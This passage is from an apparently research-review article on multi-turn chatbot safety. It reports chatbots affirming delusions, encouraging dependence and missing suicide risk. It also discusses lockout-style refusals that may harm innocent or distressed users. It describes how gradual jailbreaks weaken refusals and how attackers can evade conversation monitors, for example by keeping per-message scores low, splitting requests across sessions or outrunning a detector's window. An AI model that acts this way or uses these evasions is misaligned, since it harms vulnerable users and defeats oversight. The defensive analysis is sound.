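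Their estimates of where drift settles are less convincing. They fitted the line $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$ and took $-a/b$ as the settling level. With reminders, the estimate fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model, although they report a consistent fall. They also interpret a negative slope $b$ as a force that pulls drift back, but random variation around a fixed average would also give a slope of about $-1$, because high values would tend to be followed by lower ones. Both slopes for the 70B model are close to $-1$. For the 8B model with reminders, the slope is $-2.44$. Under the fitted equation, any departure from 17.6 would then grow by 44% and change direction at every turn, so drift would never settle there.

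The experiments are evidence that drift does not necessarily keep growing over a short conversation and that reminders can reduce it somewhat. They did not test refusals, and a stable level of drift could still lead a model to comply with a harmful request.

### Attention moving to the history

Attention weights add up to one, so a longer history can leave less weight for the current request. If a model refuses only when it gives enough weight to the harmful part of a request, a long history could prevent a refusal even when the request is stated plainly. If so, increasing attention to the request should restore the refusal.

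Du, Mo and colleagues, in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting*, found that Llama 2 gave less attention to the final request in the 22 of 100 conversations where its refusal failed than in the 78 where it did not. This correlation may not be causal, because the wording of a request might affect both the attention it receives and the chance of a refusal.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, tried an intervention on four small models. A model gives each piece of text $i$ a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights. In simplified form, the weights are

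$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is normally 1, and lowering it concentrates the weight on the highest scores. Suppose the input has four pieces, with a score of 2 for the harmful request and 1 for each of the others. Lowering $T$ to 0.5 raises the request's weight from 48% to 71%. But if a piece of the surrounding text has the score of 2 instead, and the request has 1, the same change lowers the request's weight from 17% to 10%.

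Lowering $T$ made attacks less successful on all four models, but that does not confirm the explanation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might fail because the model gives more weight to the harmful request and refuses, or because it gives more weight to the surrounding text and misses the request. Most of the attacks added text to a single message, and the only one that resembled a conversation used made-up earlier exchanges.

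### Requests that depend on earlier turns

The last message of a gradual conversation may look harmless because it refers to something in an earlier turn. The model then has to combine several turns to work out what the user wants. If this is why refusals weaken, they should return when the user states the whole aim directly.

Bullwinkel and colleagues took the final harmful answers from their five conversations and gave them back to the models, unchanged, with different amounts of the conversation history. The probes had classified more than 99% of new single exchanges correctly, but as the researchers included more turns, the probes marked less of each answer as harmful. The biggest drop usually came with the first added turn. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct request, the probes consistently marked much more of the answer as harmful. The history had therefore changed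 how the model represented the same answer.

The researchers changed the history themselves, so this is more than a correlation. However, they mostly measured internal activity instead of refusals. They acknowledge that probes trained on single exchanges may respond to some other difference between those exchanges and multi-turn conversations. Placing the same answers after equally long but unrelated conversations would help check this.

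GPT-4o mini refused some requests when Kumarappan and Mujoo sent them alone but often complied with the same requests after a conversation, so unclear wording cannot be the whole explanation. The earlier turns may have made the purpose of the requests seem legitimate, which would fit the probe results, or they may have weakened the refusals in one of the other ways.

### Do the same explanations cover re-disclosure?

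None of the five explanations accounts for most of the re-disclosure in PrivDrift. They describe how earlier turns could weaken a refusal, but the number of unrelated turns had little effect on how often models revealed a secret. Two of the three models revealed phone numbers and email addresses in nearly every dialogue, so in those cases there may have been no refusal to weaken.

Leaks seem to depend more on what developers have trained models to treat as private than on how many turns the training examples contain. A lack of training on conversations could in principle make leaks common from the start, because the secret is always in an earlier turn, but the same models almost never revealed card numbers in the same position.

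More attention to earlier turns might make an old phone number easier to repeat, but Maldonado Romero measured the models' replies, not their attention. When Marta's son asks for her number, his request is clear, and the only problem is that the model has no way to tell who he is.

If Marta had begun by asking the chatbot not to repeat her number, that request might have lost influence as the conversation moved on to Lisbon and the lump, while the number remained easy to find. A researcher could test this by adding such a request to PrivDrift's opening messages and varying how many unrelated turns follow, with and without a reminder before the final question. If leaks became more common with more turns and less common after the reminder, fading instructions would be part of the cause.

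## What happens when an ordinary conversation drifts into a sensitive subject?

Many chatbots respond less safely as a distressed user's messages become more troubling, but researchers have not shown that conversation length is the reason. A conversation can drift this way without anyone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. For example, a user may mention bad sleep and, a few turns later, hint at suicide. The chatbot may then keep the warm, agreeable tone that suited the earlier messages, or fail to connect the latest message with them.

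### An audit with simulated users

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play users with mental-health problems in conversations with nine chatbots. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment (a strong fear of abandonment). Each also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or growing close to the chatbot. Every combination was run three times with each chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations. Conversations lasted up to ten turns but ended early if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed.

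A judge model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 measures of risk, including overall concerning behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Sonnet 4.5 also played the users, which could have favoured it. When GPT-5 played the users and judged the conversations instead, Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, still below every other chatbot's score in the original audit. All nine chatbots now have successors.

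Twenty-seven doctors also rated some of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with each other's. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a single doctor, so its rating of any one reply is not very reliable.

Concerning behaviour increased with turn number, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. The published result is $F(1, 7289) = 517.73$. The $F$ statistic compares the variation that turn number accounts for with the variation left over, and a value this large is very unlikely to be chance. It does not directly show how big the increase was, but it can be converted into a share of the variation:

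$$R^2 = \frac{F}{F + 7289} = \frac{517.73}{7806.73} \approx 0.07.$$

Turn number accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores that remains after allowing for differences between conversations, so how late a reply came is a poor guide to how concerning it was. The average score still changes noticeably, since a trend of this strength amounts to about 0.8 standard deviations between the first turn and the tenth.

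Even the 7% is uncertain. The 7,289 in the statistic reflects the amount of data, yet the audit contained only 6,329 exchanges. The analysis probably used ten scores for every conversation and repeated the last score when a conversation ended early, as the researchers did when they sorted conversations by their pattern of risk. Repeated scores add no information, so they make the trend look more certain than it is. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, a preprint of the audit by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), gives $F(1, 8060) = 18.77$ for the same trend in almost the same data, which would reduce the 7% to about 0.2%. The size of the trend evidently depends a lot on the details of the analysis.

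The cause of the trend is also unclear. The simulated users had instructions to draw out failures, so they may have pressed harder as the conversation went on. The judge scored each exchange without seeing earlier turns, so the scores can't show how those turns changed the meaning of a reply.

Two further experiments help separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. Weilnhammer and colleagues took 482 conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7. In one, they replaced the user message just before that reply with a calmer version and compared the chatbot's responses to both versions. In the other, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Both changes made the chatbot's next reply less concerning, but changing the user's message had a much larger effect. Dividing the published $t$ values by $\sqrt{482}$ gives standardised effects of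 about 1.7 for the user's message and 0.4 for the chatbot's reply.

The safer reply lowered scores by about 0.4 points over the next five turns, and the effect showed no clear sign of fading. The researchers generated new user messages after the change, so some of the benefit may have come from the safer reply making the simulated user calmer.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations for about 100 turns and found that the chatbots' replies kept becoming less safe even when more of the simulated user's messages were harmless. This also suggests that the conversation history itself has some influence on the replies.

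### The same messages in a different format

In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of history more directly by keeping the user's words the same and changing how the chatbot received them. They used 12 fictional scripts of five user messages each. In eight scripts, the risk of suicide rose from turn to turn, openly or through hints. The other four showed severe distress without suicidal intent. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao in the summer of 2026, with persistent memory switched off.

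Each chatbot received each script in three formats. In the first, every message arrived alone in a new chat. In the second, each new chat contained all the user's messages so far and an instruction to consider them all. The third was an ordinary continuous conversation, which also contained the chatbot's replies. The main measure was whether the chatbot gave suitable advice to seek help outside the chat before a deadline that three experts set for each script.

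| Format | Suitable help by the deadline | Suitable help by turn 3 | Suicide risk wrongly recognised in the other four scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only | 10 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 7 of 60 |
| All user messages gathered | 21 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 60 |
| Continuous conversation | 12 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 11 of 60 |

The chatbots did little better in continuous conversations, where they had all the user's earlier messages, than when they had only the latest one. Gathering the messages helped much more. It also produced slightly more false alarms than the continuous format (13 against 11), but the difference is too small to suggest that the chatbots were simply raising more alarms regardless of what users wrote.

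The gap between the gathered and continuous formats came mainly from Doubao, which gave timely help in seven fewer of the eight suicide-risk scripts when the conversation was continuous. Gemini gave timely help in three fewer, but ChatGPT gave it in one more, so the decline was not common to all three chatbots.

The study also can't show what caused the gap. The user's words and their order stayed the same, but the gathered format removed the chatbot's replies, put everything in one message, started a new chat and added the instruction to consider all the information. Any of these changes could have helped. The scripts ignored any questions the chatbot asked, and the chatbot could see this only in the continuous format. A real person might have answered a question about suicide and given the chatbot a clearer reason to act.

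### Growing dependence on the chatbot

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When support becomes dependence*, made a similar comparison without the added instruction. They wrote 12 four-message scripts in which a user relied more and more on the chatbot, coming to prefer it to other people in half of them and gradually handing over a personal decision in the rest. Each chatbot received the user's messages either in a continuous conversation or gathered in a new chat without its earlier replies.

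Two raters judged whether each reply encouraged dependence, left decisions to the user and supported the user's contact with other people. Replies that openly encouraged dependence made up 18.1% of the total in continuous conversations and 9.7% in the gathered format. These are the numbers at each turn, out of 36 replies:

| Format | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages gathered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
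| Continuous conversation | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |

The gap widens in later turns, but the user's messages also become more dependent with each turn. Because risk and the length of the history rise together, it is unclear from the study which of them widened the gap. Wei and colleagues make the same point.

The statistical evidence for the widening is also modest. The researchers tested each of their three measures for an *interaction*, meaning that the difference between formats changed with turn number. The P values were 0.026 for encouraging dependence, 0.031 for leaving decisions to the user and 0.009 for supporting human contact. A P value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Running three tests makes it more likely that at least one value will fall below 0.05 by chance. The Holm correction accounts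 for this by multiplying the smallest P value by three and the next smallest by two, then raising any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. The corrected values are 0.027 for human contact and 0.052 for the other two, so only the interaction for human contact remains below 0.05.

An interaction between format and turn would not by itself show that the effect builds up. The two formats are the same at turn 1, because the chatbot has not yet given any replies to keep or remove, so any effect of earlier replies has to appear as a gap after that. At every turn from turn 2 onwards, the continuous conversations had about twice as many replies encouraging dependence as the other format, which fits a roughly constant effect about as well as a growing one.

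A better test would vary risk and history separately, for example by placing the same highly dependent message after one, three or ten mild turns. Researchers could also change one of the model's replies at a time and replay the recorded user messages, as *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* does. This would prevent the user from becoming calmer in response to a safer reply, as may have happened in the audit.

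The suicide and dependence studies share at least four authors and tested the same three services, so they do not independently confirm each other. But both suggest that a chatbot's own replies, or something else about an ordinary conversation, can make it less likely to respond well to a user's disclosure.

### Reminders during the conversation

If earlier replies help to keep a chatbot on the wrong course, reminders might correct it, as they did to some extent in Dongre and colleagues' synthetic tasks. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this in a small study, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Each of nine simulated users had three 12-turn conversations: one with periodic "grounding", one in which the chatbot was told once to adopt a safety-minded persona, and one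 with neither.

Judge models scored how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). The P value was 0.0078, close to 0.0039, the smallest the test can give with nine users.

However, periodic grounding and the one-time instruction differed by only 0.03 points, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about 0.2 points in either direction, at least for these nine users. The study is therefore some evidence that a safety intervention helps, but not that repeating it helps more. The researchers hid the interventions from the judges, but the scores could still be somewhat biased because a classifier could identify the type of conversation from the chatbot's style 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

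### When forgetting is dangerous

A chatbot sometimes needs to remember what a person said much earlier. Suppose Marta tells a chatbot that she no longer wants to live, and ten turns later, after discussing Lisbon, asks how to find a permanent home for her cat. The request would be ordinary on its own, but after her earlier message it could be a sign that she is preparing to die, and a safe reply would ask her about it. A model that ignored everything before the change of topic would miss the connection.

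The suicide study gives some direct evidence of this danger. When the chatbots received only the latest message, they gave suitable help later and less often than when they received all the user's messages together. The scripts had only five turns, so they do not test whether a chatbot would remember a warning from ten turns earlier.

*DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark about everyday hazards, isolates the effect of a single earlier message. In 60 test cases, it changes one user message to make a danger present or absent, and keeps the final request, the images and the chatbot's earlier replies the same. In one case, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres high. GPT-6 Sol supported going ahead in 17.2% of trials when the danger was present and 85.0% when it was absent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3.3% and 73.3%.

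Recent models can therefore use an earlier detail well, at least when the hazard is practical and the detail is clear. If an application had deleted the vehicle's height, the two versions would have been identical, and the model could only have guessed or asked for the height again. Distress is harder to handle because people often hint at it and may not repeat a disclosure that was difficult to make.

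Evidence is mixed on whether warning signs are more likely to be missed in longer conversations about mental health. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tests chatbots in conversations with simulated teenagers, cites research suggesting that detection of suicidal thoughts may become less accurate as a conversation goes on. But *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) found no such decline in a separate risk classifier that it tested on 662 conversations, including those of 19 turns or more.

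A chatbot can remember a disclosure without repeating it. Marta might want the chatbot to take her earlier message into account without ever repeating it to her son. Clearing the conversation would prevent that kind of leak, but it would also remove the chatbot's reason to check on her.

### Judging whole conversations

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tests should judge the whole conversation, not just the final reply. They want tests to record, for example, when a chatbot first confirms a delusion and whether it later corrects itself. They cite OpenAI's 40-turn test of responses about suicide and self-harm, published in October 2025. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was more stable, a difference that a single-message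 test would have missed.

Grading only the final reply also misses delays, which can make a chatbot look safer than it is. In the suicide study, chatbots that received only the latest message gave suitable help in their final reply, at turn 5, in 15 of 24 cases, but gave it by the experts' deadline in only 10.

The judge may not always need to read the whole conversation. In the audit, the average score for separate exchanges correlated at 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation. Generating replies in realistic conversations and scoring them one at a time may often be enough to rank chatbots, but it could miss harm that comes from repetition. Reassuring someone once about contamination may be harmless, but doing so every time they ask can sustain an obsessive-compulsive cycle.

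To judge a whole conversation, evaluators must also decide when the risk began. The annotators in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* usually chose the same turn, but when they disagreed, their choices were about two turns apart on average. In a five-turn script, that difference could change whether a reply counts as timely or late.

Tests of 10 or even 40 turns may be too short to capture the most serious cases. Morrin and colleagues describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT and more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. They recommend checking short tests against much longer conversations, including real transcripts that people have agreed to donate.

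Even a long transcript is also an incomplete record of how someone is doing. Two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and some of the people at highest risk say very little. Morrin and colleagues therefore suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they feel about a belief and whether they would consider evidence against it, and following up on their sleep and behaviour.

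Such follow-up could also test whether a refusal helps. A chatbot that stops abruptly when someone mentions suicide may score well for avoiding harmful content. But in psychotherapy, ending treatment early is associated with worse outcomes, and on crisis lines, a sudden disconnection can interrupt a person's recovery. A chatbot's refusal may not have the same effect, but these findings are a good reason not to count every refusal as a safe ending.

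## Can a safety system follow the direction of a conversation and step in?

Detectors that use a whole conversation can catch attacks spread over several turns, but in ordinary use most of their alarms would probably be false. A chatbot service handles far more innocent conversations than attacks, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. The error rates are also uncertain because the test conversations differ from ordinary traffic. Most existing defences still judge each turn separately (*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, 2026).

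A monitor could look for changes of subject or for signs that a conversation is heading toward harm. A change of subject is at best one clue among several. Marta's chat changes subject twice, and neither change is a reason for alarm. A monitor that reacted to every change would flag her and most people who use a chatbot for an afternoon. It would flag even more of them if it reported changes that never happened, as several models did in the Netflix tests. It would also miss attackers who stay on one subject. In 4,657 of the 48,339 jailbreak conversations in one collection, the attacker mainly rephrases the same request after a refusal.

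### Adding up risk over several turns

Suppose a monitor scores each user message from 0 (harmless) to 10 (openly harmful). An attacker moves toward a dangerous request in small steps. A nurse asks one blunt question about overdoses in an otherwise routine chat. The monitor also keeps a running total for each conversation. These are invented scores:

| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
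| Attacker's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Attacker's running total | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Nurse's score | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nurse's running total | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Both conversations have a highest score of 6, so a monitor that checks each message alone can't separate them. With an alarm threshold of 6 it flags both the nurse and the attacker, and with a threshold of 7 it flags neither.

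The running total adds each new score, subtracts 2 and never falls below zero. With $r_t$ for the score of message $t$, the total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + r_t - 2).$$

An alarm set at a total of 5 catches the attacker at the fifth message, before the final request, and does not flag the nurse. Without the subtraction, long conversations would look dangerous, because thirty harmless messages scoring 1 each would total 30, more than the attacker's 21.

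An attacker can avoid raising the total by keeping every message's score at 2 or below. That may not be hard if the monitor scores each message without its context, since a short request for "the next step" looks harmless on its own. Most of the detectors below therefore learn from examples how to combine a message with what came before. All of the detectors work within one session, so they would miss an attacker who splits a request across several sessions.

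### What the detectors keep from earlier turns

*Temporal Context Awareness* (Kulkarni and Namer, 2025) proposed one of the earlier designs, a monitor that tracks how far the meaning of the conversation has moved, whether the user's apparent intention stays consistent and how the pattern of requests develops. It combines these into a risk score that it updates as the chat goes on. A related technical note, *Scalable Evaluation of Large Language Model Prompts to Thwart Multi-turn Attacks* (Namer and Kulkarni, 2025), describes a scanner that sends the application a score for the latest turn. The application adds up the scores, so the scanner has less text to read.

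Kulkarni and Namer tested the monitor only on simulated attacks and called the results preliminary. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) later ran five multi-turn attacks against GPT-4o. Temporal Context Awareness lowered the average success rate only slightly, from 58.3% to 54.2%. Neural Barrier Function, another detector that tracks the conversation, lowered it to 50.2%. Qwen3Guard, a model they used to check turns individually, lowered it to 40.4%, so tracking the history evidently doesn't make up for judging individual messages poorly.

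*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Highflame, keeps a list of numbers that summarises the conversation so far. One network converts each new user message into numbers, and a second, called a gated recurrent unit, uses them to update the summary. In simplified form, each number $h$ in the summary changes by the rule

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde h_t,$$

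where $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate value based on the new message and the old summary, and $z_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it to use. If $z_t$ were always 0.1, a value would keep 90% of its weight after one message and about 35% after ten. The network has learned to choose $z_t$ afresh for each message, so it can hold on to a suspicious request and pass quickly over small talk. A classifier then uses both the summary and the latest message, so that a blunt request doesn't get lost in a long history.

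Albrethsen and colleagues trained the system on 437,058 conversational sequences, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. The system caught 83% of the jailbreaks, and 86% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply false alarms on about 28 of the harmless conversations, or 3.5%. It added 19 milliseconds per turn, which a user would not notice.

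The test doesn't show how much of DeepContext's lead comes from the running summary. DeepContext also beat its competitors on single messages, where it had no history to use, so some of its lead may come from its training data or from how it reads each message. The jailbreaks also tended to be longer than the harmless conversations (a median of seven turns against four), so length alone could help a detector tell them apart. Comparing DeepContext with and without the summary, on conversations of equal length, would measure the summary's contribution.

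The same test included three commercial products that developers can add to their applications. Google's Model Armor caught 54% of the multi-turn jailbreaks, Amazon's guardrail caught 40%, and Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught 11%. Judging by its published precision, Amazon's guardrail also seems to have wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless conversations. Highflame has an interest in such results, and the test did not cover the monitoring that AI companies run on their own chatbots.

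*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026), from Zscaler, another security company, describes a detector that goes back over the stored messages, including the chatbot's replies, instead of carrying a summary forward. One network processes each message separately and summarises it. A second network compares the summaries and can look back at particular words. This takes much less computation than processing the whole transcript as one long text, because such a network compares every piece of its input with every other, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The paper does not report a measured delay.

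Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, roughly half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the safe conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When they replaced the second network with a plain average of the message summaries, the detector caught 75.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%, which is good evidence that comparing messages with each other helps.

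The comparison with Claude is less convincing because 3,211 of the 5,856 jailbreaks in the test came from synthetic sets that Hu and colleagues created, and the detector's training data included similar kinds of attack. The detector may have learned features of those artificial conversations that a real attacker's messages would lack.

The safe conversations in Hu and colleagues' test include 666 synthetic ones designed to resemble attacks, for example by changing topic or going on for a long time. But they report only one false-alarm rate, 2.8%, for all 8,182 safe conversations. That is about 231 false alarms, and if all of them fell on the 666 synthetic conversations, the detector would have flagged about a third of that group. The overall rate therefore can't rule out a serious problem with harmless topic changes.

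The detector keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 turns, and cuts each message after 256 tokens. An attacker could push early messages out of its input by continuing to chat. The main test also gave the detector everything up to the last user message at once, so it doesn't show how early the detector would have raised an alarm.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A monitor can also use *activations*, the internal numbers that the chatbot's model already computes when it processes a message. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) applies this approach to privacy. It is meant to detect users who are trying to get information that an assistant may give only to some people, such as a diagnosis that a doctor may see but an insurance agent may not.

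They trained a probe on how activations change from one turn to the next. If $a_t$ is the activation after all the user's messages up to turn $t$, the change is $v_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$. The probe supplies a direction $w$ that goes with attempts to obtain forbidden information. The monitor adds up how far each change moves in that direction:

$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} v_k \cdot w = (a_t - a_0) \cdot w.$$

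The sum simplifies because every activation between the first and last is added once and subtracted once. $C_t$, which Das and Fioretto call cumulative drift, therefore depends only on where the conversation started and where it is now. If the position along $w$ goes from 1 to 3 to 6 and back to 2, the final drift is 1, the same as if it had gone straight from 1 to 2. A conversation that stays mildly suspicious for twenty turns doesn't build up a higher score, although it could with a true running total. Earlier messages can still affect the score, because the model processes them all before the monitor reads $a_t$.

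In the main multi-turn test, simulated users tried to get private details from an insurance assistant. The NeuroFilter monitor caught every attack. Llama Guard 4, a general safety classifier, missed 65% of them and flagged every harmless conversation. A system of language-model "firewalls" missed 2.5% but removed so much information that the assistant couldn't finish any ordinary task. NeuroFilter added 0.063 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 milliseconds for Llama Guard and 2.8 seconds for the firewalls.

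The test was small, with at most 80 attacks in each of the two sets of conversations, and half of those were used for training. If the monitor caught 40 out of 40 attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Das and Fioretto also report a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which is impossible with so few harmless conversations, since one false alarm in 40 is already 2.5%. The figure may be a proportion mislabelled as a percentage, in which case the rate was 5%.

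The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a closed model through an API cannot apply it. The probe's direction also depends on the privacy setting, so an insurer and a company with a scheduling assistant would probably each need to train their own probe. Finally, the method assumes that the assistant knows or can infer the user's role, which the usual chat format does not show.

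### Harmless conversations from real users

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) gives the most serious warning about published detection rates. It tests GradSafe, a method designed for single messages. GradSafe pairs the user's message with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and calculates the *gradient*, which describes how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of that opening. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction, so GradSafe scores a message by how closely its gradient matches that direction.

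Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to conversations by scoring groups of consecutive user messages and taking the highest score. They compared 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks with 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, and then with 2,000 real ones from WildChat. They measured separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

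With groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. The alarm threshold that worked best on the synthetic set wrongly flagged 8.7% of those conversations but 90.9% of the real ones.

The synthetic conversations were also shorter, mostly two turns, and a longer conversation gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Length alone probably doesn't explain such a large jump. If each message had an independent 4.5% chance of causing a false alarm, the rate would be about 9% after two messages and 28% after seven. Real conversations also include role-play, emotional language and technical questions about sensitive subjects, which the polished synthetic ones lacked. Some WildChat conversations in the harmless set contain jailbreak templates, so a few of the "false" alarms may have been reasonable.

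Adding more of the conversation did not reliably help, and the results varied with the attack and the model:

| Attacks and target model | One message at a time | Groups of three | All user messages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Written by people, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

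On Llama, the best setting for the human-written attacks caught only 51% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of real conversations. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the signal from the dangerous one. DeepContext's developers similarly found that none of the general safety models they tested did better with the full conversation than with its last five turns. But in the Zscaler experiment, a network trained to compare messages did much better than one that averaged them. A longer history seems to help only if the detector has been trained to pick out the relevant signals in it.

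The successful Crescendo attacks scored lower than ordinary conversations, probably because the user's messages stay polite and formal while the harmful material appears in the model's replies. GradSafe, as Sheta and colleagues used it, reads only the user's messages. A detector that also reads the replies has more evidence, but it may not catch the attack until the model has already written something harmful.

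These results show that a company should set its alarm threshold using its own users' conversations before it relies on a published rate. They don't show that DeepContext or the Zscaler detector would fail in the same way. Both tests included real chats, and 2,800 of Zscaler's safe conversations came from WildChat, the same source.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations and 100 of them are attacks. A detector catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, for a total of 590, so only 16% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of conversations are attacks, $s$ is the share of attacks caught and $f$ is the share of other conversations wrongly flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

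$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The table applies the same calculation to the published rates, on the generous assumption that they would hold in ordinary use:

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Zscaler's detector | 92 | 279 | 25% |
| DeepContext | 83 | about 350 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78 | 574 | 12% |

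In Zscaler's own test, 96% of the detector's alarms were right. The figure differs here because attacks made up 42% of that test but only 1% of this example. If attacks made up 0.1%, about 2% of the alarms from the detector in the first row would be right.

If 1% of conversations are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of them must wrongly flag fewer than 1% of the harmless ones for half its alarms to be right. Adding a second check could achieve this with fewer resources than a better detector. Suppose each check catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 10,000 conversations, both checks would flag about 90 attacks and 25 harmless conversations, so 78% of the alarms would be right. In practice the figure would be lower because the mistakes would overlap. For example, if one detector misclassifies a conversation about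 computer security, another is likely to do the same.

The number of alarms also limits human review, since checking 590 of them at two minutes each would take about 20 hours. Reviewers would also intrude on people's privacy, and most of those people would have done nothing wrong. If a detector flagged Marta's chat, a stranger would see her phone number, her travel dates and her worry about the lump.

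### Refusing by degrees

When most alarms are false, a service should not respond more harshly than the evidence justifies. It could answer cautiously, warn the user or ask what the information is for, and refuse only when the evidence is stronger. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that, as the risk rises, an application could restrict access to sensitive databases or ask a person to approve an action without ending the session abruptly, but they have not tested this. An application could also clear some of the conversation, but this would remove context that an innocent user may need.

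In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a system with three levels of response. A language model gives the current request a risk score $R$ from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation as a whole looks malicious and whether an earlier reply may have helped someone cause harm. The system combines these into a score $F$. If $F$ is 2 or below, the chatbot answers normally. Between 2 and 3.5, it answers with extra safety constraints, and above 3.5 it refuses.

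The formula gives the history less weight as the current request becomes more serious:

$$F = R + \left(1 - \frac{R-1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha h^2 + \beta p^2}.$$

Here $h$ and $p$ are the warnings from the conversation and the earlier reply, each zero if there is no warning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are their weights. Suppose each warning has a value of 2 and both weights are 0.5. A request with $R = 3$ gets a constrained answer if there are no warnings. With both warnings, $F = 3 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$ and the chatbot refuses. A milder request with $R = 2$ goes from a normal answer to a constrained one, because $F$ rises from 2 to 3.5.

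The system adds a penalty when the score has risen over three turns, though the rule as Ma and colleagues write it also penalises a score that stays level. Once the chatbot has refused, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

On Llama 3 8B, THRD reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, from 86.7% to 1.6%. Without the permanent refusal, the rate was 5.2%, so most of the protection came from the other parts. The system first refused at the second turn or later in 71% of attacks on Llama and 82% on Qwen2.5 7B, which suggests that checking only the opening message would miss many attacks.

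The order of the turns made little difference. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history before the system assessed it, the success rate of another attack rose only from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama and from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen. Most of the useful information was apparently in the content of the earlier turns. Order may matter more for subtler attacks, since the system caught nearly all of the attacks in this test within three turns.

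THRD increased wrongful refusals by only 2.8 percentage points on each model, but the test used single, safe questions that sound dangerous, so it could not measure how permanent refusal would affect long, innocent conversations. If each harmless turn had an independent 1% chance of causing a refusal, about 18% of 20-turn conversations would lock the user out. A lockout could be especially harmful to a distressed user who has just mentioned suicide. The system also took about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 seconds on Llama, which is too slow for ordinary chat.

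### Misleading an automated attacker

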